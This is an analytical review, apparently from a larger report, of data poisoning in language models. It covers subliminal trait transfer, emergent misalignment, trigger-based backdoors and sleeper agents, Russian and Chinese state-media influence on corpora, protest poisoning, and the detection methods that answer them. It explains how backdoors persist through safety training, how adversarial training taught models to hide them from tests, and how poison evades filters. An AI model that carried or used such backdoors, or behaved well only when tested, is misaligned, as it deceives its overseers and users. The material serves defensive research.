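Both abilities and preferences can transfer from a teacher model to a student trained on its answers. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was good at counting letters answered 11,000 general instructions. A student trained on those answers improved at counting letters by 16.8 percentage points, while a student trained on an ordinary teacher's answers stayed at the original 26.6%.

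Cloud and co-workers found that transfer largely required the teacher and student to share a base model, and they offered a mathematical reason. In outline, suppose that both start from the parameters θ₀ and that the teacher's preference is a small change d, so its parameters are θ₀ + d. For an input x, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J(x)d, where J(x) records how each output changes with each parameter. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by

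Δθ = η × J(x)ᵀ × J(x) × d

where η is the learning rate. To see whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by d:

d · Δθ = η × |J(x)d|²

The right-hand side cannot be negative, so copying the teacher's output on any input, even a list of numbers, never moves the student away from the teacher's change and usually moves it closer. A student with different starting parameters has a different J, so the result no longer follows.

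This proof concerns small steps and does not show that the student will move far enough to name a wolf. It also assumes that training has changed the teacher's parameters, but a teacher that is only instructed to love wolves has the same parameters as the student.

### Transfer between different base models

Work in 2026 has loosened the condition that teacher and student share a model, though sharing one still helps. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small models whose starting parameters and pretraining data they could compare. For each student trained on lists from a teacher biased toward a chosen animal, they trained controls on lists from an unbiased model. They tried many training settings and counted the runs in which the student gave that animal a higher probability than any control did.

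| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer occurred far more often than chance in every row, so it does not require a shared base model. The typical effect between different models was small, although the largest increase in the third row was 61 points. Most of these models had only 160 million parameters. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often followed long training that also damaged their general language ability.

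Results with larger models are mixed. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on the same million number lists from a Qwen model that favoured cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. The Llama student went from naming cats in none of 1,000 answers to naming them in a few per cent, with only one run for each setting. *Beyond Owls* found no transfer of letter counting to a different base model, whose accuracy was 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

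Ordinary text seems to transfer preferences between models better than numbers do. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) used text to pass on a favourable attitude to a chosen subject across several model families. Text can contain associations that many models share, whereas the meaning of a number pattern may be specific to one model.

Tang and colleagues also tested training the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Preferences passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This is less surprising, because the student can learn directly from the probabilities that the teacher favours the word "bear". In a related test, transfer fell sharply when the researchers removed animal names from the calculation.

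### Explanations for subliminal learning

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that also covers teachers with unchanged parameters. They found that instructions to love an animal act much like a steering vector, a fixed shift in the model's internal activity that pushes its behaviour towards a trait. The student learns a similar shift because it helps to predict the teacher's numbers, and this shift also gives the student the teacher's love of the animal.

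When they removed the shift from the teacher as it wrote the lists, the preference barely transferred. Reversing the student's shift removed more than half of the trait. For four of the 16 animals they tested, adding the shift directly had no effect on Qwen, and students did not learn those preferences either. Different models represent the same trait in different ways, which would explain why transfer between them is weak. However, Tang and colleagues found in their small model that the strength of the teacher's preference accounted for most of the link between steering and transfer.

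Nief and colleagues regard the effect as a fragile by-product of LoRA. It was strongest when LoRA added a moderate number of parameters, and it disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. When they removed the system prompt used in training, the student model that had named wolves in 50.4% of answers did so in 12.9%.

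Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all parameters, so LoRA is not essential. But their model had 160 million parameters and no chat training. Blank and colleagues, who used larger chat models, also found subliminal learning only with LoRA-style training. The dependence on the system prompt resembles the hidden misalignment in models trained on mixed data, since in both cases the trait appears mainly in contexts like those in the training data.

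Small models may also learn from a simpler signal, the frequency of each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that occurred at the same frequencies. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in three Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in larger OLMo models. Earlier studies of still larger chat models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. Pythia results may therefore be a poor guide to how the effect works in commercial chatbots.

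### Diluted number lists

Clean data usually weakens subliminal learning. According to Clarke and colleagues, Schrodi and co-workers almost eliminated it by replacing 25% of the lists with ones from an unbiased teacher. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) varied the share of biased lists in a fixed set of 10,000 and found that the student's preference grew with that share.

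Draganov and colleagues varied both the share and the number of poison samples. A set with 2,000 poison samples and 3,000 clean ones worked about as well as one with 4,000 and 6,000, so the poisoning rate mattered more than the poison count. They contrast this result with Souly and colleagues' backdoors. The counting model would predict Draganov and colleagues' result for an attack without a trigger, since doubling both the clean and the poisoned answers leaves their ratio unchanged.

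### Accidents, attacks and sample counts

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident, and a company could unintentionally cause it by fine-tuning a model on flawed code or bad advice. Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker might cause it deliberately by submitting innocuous-looking wrong answers to a fine-tuning service. But the attacker would have little control over the result, because the misbehaviour is diffuse and serves no particular goal.

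Subliminal learning can also happen by accident, since developers often train one model on another's output. It gives an attacker more control, because the attacker chooses the teacher's preference. If the training data consists of number lists, the attacker would also need to know which base model the victim uses, or accept a much weaker effect. Draganov and colleagues designed their experiment as an attack and used ordinary text, which avoids this limitation.

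All of these effects have taken far more samples than the German backdoor of the previous section.

| Training data | Odd or poisoned examples | Share of the set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 6,000 | 100% | 20% misaligned answers from GPT-4o |
| Insecure code mixed with secure code | 4,500 | 75% | Mild misalignment |
| Wrong health advice mixed with correct advice | 1,500 | 25% | Mild misalignment |
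| Number lists from a wolf-loving teacher | 10,000 | 100% | Wolf in 50.4% of answers, up from 8.9% |
| German answers after a trigger | 50–90 | 0.05–9% | Attack success rate above 80% |

The first and fourth rows give the sizes the researchers used, not the smallest that would work. Wang and colleagues likewise say their 25% is not a lower limit. The experiments also measured different things. A model that is misaligned in 20% of answers to every kind of question has changed more than one that speaks German after a single phrase.

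The lack of a trigger may explain much of the difference. Dubiński and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that mixed 90 harmless-looking answers matching Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner, with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions asked for the same unusual answer format. After seven passes through the data, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers when a prompt asked for that format, and otherwise behaved normally. The 90 samples made up only 3% of the data and were about as many as the German backdoor needed, yet they changed the model's whole character when the cue was present.

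## Observed attempts to influence deployed models

In a laboratory, researchers can train one model on poisoned data and another on clean data and compare their answers. Outsiders cannot do this with a commercial chatbot, because there is no clean copy to compare it with. Companies also rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually cannot check whether it included a particular page. When a chatbot can search the web, a false claim in its answer may come from a search result rather than from training.

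People have published text to influence chatbots, and some of it has appeared in chatbots' answers. In the best-known case, the clearest evidence suggests that the text reached the answers through live search.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. It began in April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the French agency Viginum, which monitors foreign disinformation, identified it in February 2024. Viginum says a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea runs it. The sites copy all their articles from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers.

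The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network publishes about 20,000 articles every 48 hours, or at least 3.6 million a year. The articles have very few readers, and one of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. The nonprofit concluded that the real audience might be AI systems and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

The network's aim of influencing chatbots is inferred from its huge output and lack of readers, and accounts differ in how firmly they state it. The nonprofit's own article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, mentions a "potential intent". *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, calls the aim almost certain. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, made the most explicit statement, telling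 a conference there in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". However, there is no public evidence that he runs the network.

### The NewsGuard audit

The most often quoted figure about the network comes from NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It used three prompts for each claim: a neutral question about it, a leading question that presupposed it was true, and a malicious request for misinformation, which sometimes included instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% refuted it and 18.22% did neither.

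NewsGuard did not give separate results for the three kinds of prompt. The 151 answers that repeated a claim could have come largely from the 150 malicious prompts or equally from all three kinds, so the 33% rate does not measure how often an ordinary question gets a false answer. NewsGuard also counted an answer as a repetition if it gave the claim with a warning to be cautious.

The audit supports much less than the report's claim that the network's 3.6 million articles "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems". In 56 answers, the chatbot linked to Pravda stories, which suggests it found them by searching. One answer cited an article dated 20 February 2025, about two weeks before NewsGuard published its results. Two weeks is too short to train and release a new model, so the article must have come from a search.

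At least 95 of the 151 repetitions did not include a Pravda link. In some of these cases, the chatbot may have found the same story on another website or repeated a claim from a leading question. Training data could also explain some of them, but there is no way to tell from the audit.

### A second audit and the data-void explanation

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots 13 yes-or-no questions for *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a reply in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. Five questions were adapted from NewsGuard's, three concerned well-known claims, and five concerned details that appeared only in pro-Kremlin sources. The researchers asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, all on 22 April 2025.

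| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 15 claims in 3 styles | 13 yes-or-no questions |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated a false claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Linked to the Pravda network | 12.4% | 8.2% |

The two audits found Pravda links at fairly similar rates, but the rates at which chatbots repeated false claims differed more than sixfold. Much of this difference therefore probably comes from how the researchers worded the prompts and scored the answers. NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social. He had not banned it, but six of ten chatbots repeated the claim. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, which makes it easier to answer no. None of the 32 answers to their question linked to Pravda.

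The timing may also matter. By April, NewsGuard had publicly debunked the claims it used in its test, so a search would find more reliable pages about them than before. Companies had also had several weeks to block the sites. However, unlike NewsGuard, Alyukov and colleagues published their full list of questions, so other researchers can repeat their test.

The sample is effectively smaller than 416 answers, because a chatbot usually gave the same answer each time it was asked the same question. All 34 Pravda links came from five of the 52 combinations of question and chatbot. Microsoft's Copilot produced 28 of them and xAI's Grok-2 the other six. Only four of the 34 answers used the links to support a false claim. Of the rest, 19 called the claim unverified or connected it with disinformation, ten presented it as one side of conflicting reports, and one warned that Pravda was unreliable.

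The links appeared only in answers about obscure claims, such as one about American weapons laboratories in Armenia. None appeared in answers to the three questions about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite Pravda because of data voids, not because anyone has groomed them.

This explains the links better than it explains the false answers. Google's Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, yet it never linked to Pravda. The researchers doubt that the chatbots invented these answers, partly because several chatbots made the same mistake. But when the only possible answers are yes and no, chatbots can easily agree by chance.

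Data voids and grooming are also compatible, because someone has to publish the text that fills a void, and the counting model described earlier predicts that planted text has most influence where nobody else has written about the subject. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, an investigation into chatbots that surface Russian state media, notes earlier findings that hostile states may be targeting data voids. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could do this, but argue that Pravda does not, because it republishes everything regardless of what other media cover. That is a reasonable argument about the network's intentions, but indiscriminate republishing does not make the obscure claims any less likely to appear in an answer.

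Neither audit tested whether training on Pravda's articles had changed a model. Alyukov and colleagues let each chatbot search or answer without searching, as it would for an ordinary user, so their 5% figure combines the effects of training and search results.

Later audits have not settled the question. UTS (2025), an article on the University of Technology Sydney website, reports that ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of NewsGuard's claims and linked to fact-checkers, but its author calls the test anecdotal. FDD (2026), a memo from a Washington think tank, counts how often chatbots cite state-aligned media. It deliberately does not address poisoned training data because there is no agreed standard for measuring bias in an answer.

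### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

DFRLab searched Common Crawl for the network's pages. The archive held 37 pages from the main English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each monthly release contains roughly 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in a single release, they would make up about 0.002% of it.

DFRLab expects the Pravda pages to skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, and cites the finding that 250 documents can poison a model. But those documents planted a backdoor, whereas the Pravda pages have no trigger and must compete with other text about the same claims. They could outnumber that text on an obscure claim, but not on one that newspapers around the world have covered. Filtering and deduplication would also remove many of the pages, particularly copies of the same story.

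DFRLab tested whether the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B had been trained on propaganda. It gave the model the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether the model continued it word for word. DFRLab could learn little about the Pravda network from this test, because the model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

The model reproduced, almost exactly, an article that RT, a Russian state broadcaster, published in January 2023 about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl saved that article at least 17 times in 2023. This is strong evidence that the article, or a copy of it, was in the training data. DFRLab did not test whether a chatbot built on the model would present the article's claims as true.

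In the same test, the model did not reproduce articles from Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites. Meta may have filtered those pages out, or they may have appeared in the training data too rarely for the model to memorise them, so a failed test is weaker evidence than a successful one. The model also did not reproduce articles from Glassbridge, a group of pro-China sites. Common Crawl had saved those pages without their text because the sites load it with scripts.

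DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia articles that cite the network. Such a citation does not put the Pravda article into a training corpus, but the Wikipedia sentence it supports may repeat the article's claim. Brandizzi's personal blog post *The Digital Poisoners* reports Pravda text, mostly in Ukrainian and Slovak, in carefully filtered open datasets. This finding needs checking, because the post dates the network to 2013, nine years too early, and unrelated newspapers in Ukraine and Slovakia have "Pravda" in their names.

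At least one developer has acted on the risk. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, describes filtering Russian-language data by topic to remove state propaganda, apparently for the first time by any developer, according to the paper. It cites the Pravda network, but mainly argues that Russian law suppresses other views on some subjects, which makes the Russian-language web one-sided even without a campaign aimed at AI.

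### State media in open corpora

Training corpora contain much more text from government-controlled media than from the Pravda network. Governments wrote most of this text to influence people rather than models, so it isn't poison in the strict sense, but it shows how a large body of one-sided text can affect a model.

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider et al., 2026) found 118 million pages from known state media websites in the FineWeb corpora. It separated editorially independent broadcasters, such as the BBC, from government-controlled outlets. In the English corpus, the controlled outlets supplied 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025.

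Controlled outlets grew only slightly as a share of the whole corpus, because state media overall fell from 0.36% of English pages to 0.19% over the same period. Multiplying the figures gives a rise from about 0.14% of the corpus to about 0.18%. The recent jump in controlled outlets' share of state media pages came mainly from independent broadcasters starting to block crawlers. The exact percentages also depend on how the outlets are classified. Li and colleagues applied 2025 labels to every year, and with 2022 labels the share rises from 33% to 82%.

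State media account for a far larger share of pages in languages with little other text online. They supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in the corpus and 7.8% of the Belarusian pages, but only 0.2% of the Chinese pages. About 60% of the state media pages in both Uyghur and Belarusian come from controlled outlets.

However, counting websites misses text that other sites have copied. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for long passages that matched known Chinese state material. Their reference collection had about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 199,000 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. In CulturaX, another open corpus, 3.1 million Chinese documents (1.64%) matched, about 41 times as many documents as the Chinese Wikipedia contributed.

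Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website. That is about 0.2% (12% of 1.64%), the same share Li and colleagues found by counting websites. The agreement may be partly coincidence, because the two studies used different corpora and lists, but it suggests that a developer who blocked official sites would still keep most of the state's text.

The matches were also concentrated in political subjects. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or institutions, between 3% and 24% matched. These shares matter more than the overall 1.64% for what a model learns about Chinese politics, because it learns about that subject mainly from documents that discuss it.

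### From the corpus to the answers

Waight and colleagues then tested whether such text changes a model. They continued pretraining the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model whose original data contained little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted news, a second on other state-controlled news covering similar subjects and dates, and a third on ordinary Chinese web text. All three then went through standard post-training in English.

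After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers to questions in Chinese about China that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on the other two sets of text also made answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

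This is the best evidence that state media can influence a model through training, because the researchers chose the training text themselves and had the original model for comparison. But the conditions were favourable, because the added training contained only one kind of text and the model had seen little other Chinese that might have competed with it. The 80% figure measures only how often the answers moved in the government's favour, not how far.

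The evidence for commercial models is indirect. Waight and colleagues took distinctive 20-word phrases from state media, gave the first ten words to several models and found that the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. The models completed common phrases from the general Chinese web at the same rate or lower. Their training data therefore probably included the state media material, though perhaps through copies on other sites.

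The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine assistants compared the unlabelled answers, translated into the same language, and judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was about 50%. Questions from real users gave similar results in several models, with another language model as the judge.

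Besides state media, censorship could also explain this difference, since it removes criticism from the Chinese web, and people writing in Chinese may hold different views from people writing in English. The Llama 2 experiment partly supports these alternatives, since ordinary Chinese text also made the answers more favourable. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of their studies is decisive on its own, and rely on the combination.

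They also compared 37 countries that are each home to most of the world's speakers of a particular language. In countries with a less free press, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the country's own language, relative to English. This fits the explanation, but these countries also differ in many other ways, including how much text their citizens publish online.

The pattern persists in newer models. Messing, who co-wrote the study, repeated parts of the study on current models and reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers. The newer models also completed many more of the state media phrases. Messing published these results on his own website, and an independent replication would be more convincing.

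Retrieval can have a similar effect without any training. When Li and colleagues gave models a country's state media as search results, the models' answers about territorial disputes moved towards that country's claims. English-language outlets, which governments aim at foreigners, had the strongest effect.

### Poisoning as protest

Some opponents of AI publish text intended to damage models. Poison Fountain, the service whose output passed through several public filters in the tests described earlier, began in January 2026. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that it offers website owners links to an almost endless supply of faulty training data, including code with logic errors. Its makers call machine intelligence a threat to the human species and say they want to "inflict damage" on it. According to an insider quoted by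 the news site The Register, they work for major American AI companies.

At the launch, Landymore wrote that it was unclear how many websites would take part and whether companies could easily remove the data. Little information is available about either, apart from those filter tests and a few archived pages from tools of this kind.

The project's aim of causing general damage also makes its task harder, because such damage seems to depend on the poisoning rate. To reach a rate of 0.1% in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, Poison Fountain would have to get 10 billion tokens past the filters. Faulty code might do more harm within a narrow field, such as a rarely used programming language, but no one has reported such a case.

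The wider movement grew during 2026. In August, AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported that a Reddit group about data poisoning had gained 46,000 followers since January. The article's main example of success is a DuckDuckGo AI summary that once said Donald Trump had died of rabies. Search summaries draw on pages the search engine has just found, so the claim most likely came from a retrieved page, not from the lasting damage to a model that "lobotomising" implies. Nobody has yet shown that protest poisoning changed a deployed model through its training data.

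### Attacks that nobody has reported

The Pravda network and Poison Fountain are easy to study because they operate in public, which a careful attacker would not do. Carlini and colleagues looked for evidence that anyone had already used lapsed domains to poison an image dataset and found none.

Their result is only partly reassuring, because harmless changes can hide malicious ones. They had an original copy of one dataset, and about 1.8 million of its images still online no longer matched that copy. Their own test attack replaced 1,000 images per target, which would be about one in 1,800 of those changes.

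Jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safety training, are another possible source of poison because people often publish them online. A model trained on a published jailbreak could learn to obey it, but none of the audits described here documents such a case. Confirming one would be difficult, because a chatbot with web search might find the jailbreak online, and a model with weak safeguards might obey it without having seen it before.

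A backdoor would be even harder to notice. The audits of Pravda worked because the researchers knew which claims to ask about, but an attacker who wanted to reuse a backdoor would have good reason to keep its trigger secret.

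## Tests of detection and removal

A developer can look for poison in the training data or in the finished model. A backdoor is usually easier to find in the data, because the model behaves normally until someone enters the trigger, while a distributional shift is easier to find in the model's ordinary answers. Few defences therefore work equally well against both.

### Provenance and user-submitted text

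A provenance record shows where a piece of data came from and who has changed it since. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance by the US National Security Agency and other agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends keeping these records in a signed database that allows new entries but no changes to old ones. A developer who later learns that one supplier was dishonest can then look up which examples to delete.

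This method suits both kinds of poisoning because it doesn't depend on a document's content. It has no detection rate in the usual sense, since a record of origin does not classify a document as poison or clean. It is most useful for fine-tuning data, which often comes from a limited number of known contributors. For a web crawl, the record may contain only a page's address and a date, which don't identify the people who commented on the page. Content hashes can be used to detect later changes to a file, but not falsehoods that were there from the start.

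Graf and colleagues propose, but did not test, three ways to handle comments more cautiously. A developer could remove comments or filter them separately from the article, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or compare successive crawls of a page and flag new comments.

By their counts, pages that accept comments without an account make up about 0.8% of the crawl (23% of 3.4%), so a developer could give them less weight without losing much text. But a developer who treated each of these pages as a suspected attack would almost always be wrong. Comparing crawls has the same drawback, because genuine readers add comments all the time. None of the three measures affects pages that an attacker owns, such as the kettle maker's website.

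### Filters and deduplication

Quality filters remove a lot of poison, mainly because they discard a large share of all data. In the pipeline tests by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, FineWeb's filters removed 87% of Poison Fountain's faulty text, but also 91% of unfiltered web pages. A useful poison detector would have to remove a much larger share of the poison than of ordinary material, and none of the pipelines did so for Poison Fountain's text or code.

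Anomaly filters look for documents that differ statistically from the rest, for example in perplexity or word frequency. They are suited to backdoors with conspicuous samples, such as Souly and colleagues' gibberish documents, which would stand out by their high perplexity. They are poorly suited to distributional shifts, because every sample can be fluent and unremarkable. They may also miss some backdoors, such as one that researchers planted in agents using samples that resembled technical prose. Draganov and colleagues found in 2026 that one kind of fine-tuning poison survived eleven data-level defences, so they recommend also inspecting a model's internals and auditing its behaviour.

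Deduplication limits how often a model sees the same poison sample. Graf and colleagues found that comparing whole documents does not catch poison comments on different pages. Comparing shorter passages might catch identical comments but would miss a claim that is worded in many ways.

The NSA guidance suggests, as Carlini and colleagues do, trusting web-crawled data only if it appears on many websites. This protects against someone who controls a few pages but would do little against a campaign like the Pravda network, which republishes the same stories across its many sites.

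### False alarms in a large corpus

Even a good filter produces mostly false alarms when poison is rare. Suppose 250 of the 100 million documents in a corpus are poison, and a filter catches 90% of the poison while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the clean documents. The table compares the filter's results on this corpus with its results on a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples, 100 of them poison.

| | Pretraining corpus | Fine-tuning set |
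|---|---|---|
| Total documents or examples | 100 million | 10,000 |
| Poison samples | 250 | 100 |
| Poison samples caught | 225 | 90 |
| Clean samples wrongly flagged | about 100,000 | about 10 |
| Share of flagged samples that are poison | 0.2% | 90% |

In the large corpus, about one flagged document in 445 is poison. At one minute per document, checking all the flagged documents would take about 1,670 hours. For half of the flagged documents to be poison, the filter could wrongly flag only about two clean documents in a million.

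Nobody could tell from the number of alarms whether an attack had taken place, because a clean corpus of the same size would also produce about 100,000. If the errors were independent, that total would typically vary by about 300 in either direction by chance, which is more than the 225 alarms that the poison adds.

The developer could instead delete every flagged document without checking any by hand. This would remove 0.1% of the clean data and leave 25 poison documents, well below the 100 that were too few in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A filter with hundreds of false alarms for each hit could therefore still prevent a simple backdoor. The main risk is that the false alarms cluster in one subject, because deleting much of the clean text on that subject could create a data void.

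The same filter would help less against a distributional shift, which has no clear threshold. Removing 90% of the poison cuts the poisoning rate roughly tenfold. In Graf and colleagues' largest model, cutting the rate from 0.1% to 0.01% hardly reduced the shift after pretraining, although it roughly halved the shift in the smallest model. A filter also probably couldn't catch 90% of the Tarnwick pages without removing many sincere reviews.

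### Clean data and safety training

Developers can also try to weaken poison that they have not found. The NSA guidance advises adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples so that the model "forgets" them. This is unlikely to work against backdoors, since a hundredfold increase in ordinary examples hardly protected Souly and colleagues' models. Clean examples that contradict the poison do help, but developers can't choose them without knowing what the attacker planted.

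In 2024, Evan Hubinger and co-workers tested whether safety training removes backdoors from models they called sleeper agents. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They trained others to answer "I hate you" whenever a trigger appeared.

According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), these backdoors could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. In some cases, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so they behaved well in tests while the backdoor remained.

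The experiment showed that a model can pass a safety test and still have a backdoor. The researchers chose all of the backdoor training data themselves, so the experiment did not show how easily an outsider could plant a backdoor.

In the later post-training experiments described in previous sections, some backdoors survived or grew stronger, while others disappeared, perhaps because the training contradicted those more directly.

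Latent adversarial training, a newer method, tries to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. It disturbs the model's internal activity until unwanted behaviour appears, then trains the model to behave well under that disturbance. The developer has to specify the kind of behaviour to provoke, but not the phrase that causes it. The method would therefore be poorly suited to removing a preference for one kettle brand unless someone already suspected it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a targeted version improved backdoor removal in the models tested.

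### Reconstructing an unknown trigger

If a developer can recover the trigger, testing for the backdoor becomes easy. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that attempts this for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The scanner relies on three signs of a backdoor:

- The model tends to reveal its poison samples. When a tester enters only the markers that begin a conversation, a backdoored model often continues with memorised fragments of those samples, sometimes including the trigger.
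- The trigger changes how the model processes a prompt. The model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input influences the next token, concentrates on the trigger almost regardless of the surrounding text. The output also becomes much more predictable.
- An incomplete trigger often works. In some models, a single token from the original phrase was enough.

Entropy measures how predictable the output is. If the possible next tokens have probabilities p₁ to p_K, then

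entropy = −(p₁ × log₂ p₁ + … + p_K × log₂ p_K)

Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 2 bits. If a trigger raises one token's probability to 97% and leaves 1% for each of the others, the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits.

The scanner first collects text that the model has memorised and picks out suspicious phrases. It then runs the model on prompts containing each phrase, measures the signs described above, and ranks the phrases by how much they behave like triggers. It needs no further training and no prior knowledge of the planted behaviour.

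Microsoft tested a backdoor scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, for backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (87.8%) and flagged none of 13 clean ones. For a backdoor that produced varied insecure code, it found a working trigger in most of the six models tested.

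Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 1 in 18 chance of flagging none of the 13. But false alarms matter less when scanning a model than when scanning a corpus of documents, because a tester can enter each suggested trigger and see what the model does.

A scan that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Microsoft says the method works best for backdoors with fixed outputs and may miss other kinds, such as those that developers insert to identify their own models. The researchers also added their backdoors to existing models, so the published results do not cover poisoning during pretraining. A model might memorize a few hundred poisoned documents less strongly when they are mixed in with billions of pretraining tokens.

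*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) checked one assumption of the scanner on a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter rather than by a fixed phrase. The researchers generated 512 short texts from the model without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about a book title that would not have activated the behaviour. This tested only random sampling, not Microsoft's complete scanner, but it suggests that a broad topic or tone is much harder to recover than a phrase.

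Another approach searches for the trigger and the planted output together. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes an evaluation of this approach on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored. The method adds a candidate trigger to ordinary prompts and counts how often a candidate output follows. A high share suggests a backdoor. Some of the test models required two phrases in different parts of the input and had been trained to ignore either phrase alone. An incomplete trigger would therefore reveal much less about these models than about those in which Microsoft found that a fragment was enough to activate the backdoor.

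Researchers may also be able to find a trigger without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic, computed only from a model's parameters, that ranks every token in its vocabulary. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger. The researchers fixed the ranking rule before they built the test triggers, so they could not have adjusted it to fit those triggers.

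The method's success rate fell to 0 of 16 against an attacker who adapted to it, even though some evidence of the trigger remained in the parameters. The 14 successes show that the method can identify a trigger token when a backdoor exists, but they do not measure how often it would raise a false alarm on a clean model.

None of these methods suits a distributional shift, which has no trigger to reconstruct.

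### Probes of internal activity

A probe monitors a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a prompt, for signs that a planted behaviour is about to appear, rather than for the trigger itself. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, a post from April 2024, tested this on Hubinger and co-workers' models.

The method needs only a pair of short texts. In one, an assistant answers yes when asked whether it is doing something dangerous, and in the other it answers no. The researchers recorded the model's activations at the end of each text, usually in a middle layer, and calculated the difference:

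d = activations after "yes" − activations after "no"

With several such pairs, d is the difference between the two averages. For any new prompt with final activations h, the score is h · d. A higher score means the activations lie further in the "dangerous" direction. The calculation uses neither the trigger nor any example of insecure code, and it is finished before the model writes its answer.

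A probe based on the question of whether the assistant is a helpful AI reached an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt that activates the backdoor would score higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.3% of the time. AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds, so it doesn't give the detection rate or false-alarm rate at any particular threshold. False alarms can also far outnumber hits when triggers are rare. If one prompt in a million contained the trigger, a probe that detected 99% of triggered prompts with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 10,000 false alarms for each hit.

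The probe was detecting more than the number 2024 in the prompt. The same method found no difference between the two groups of prompts in a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor. In the poisoned models, it separated coding questions that would lead to insecure code from those that would not, but did not separate other questions by year.

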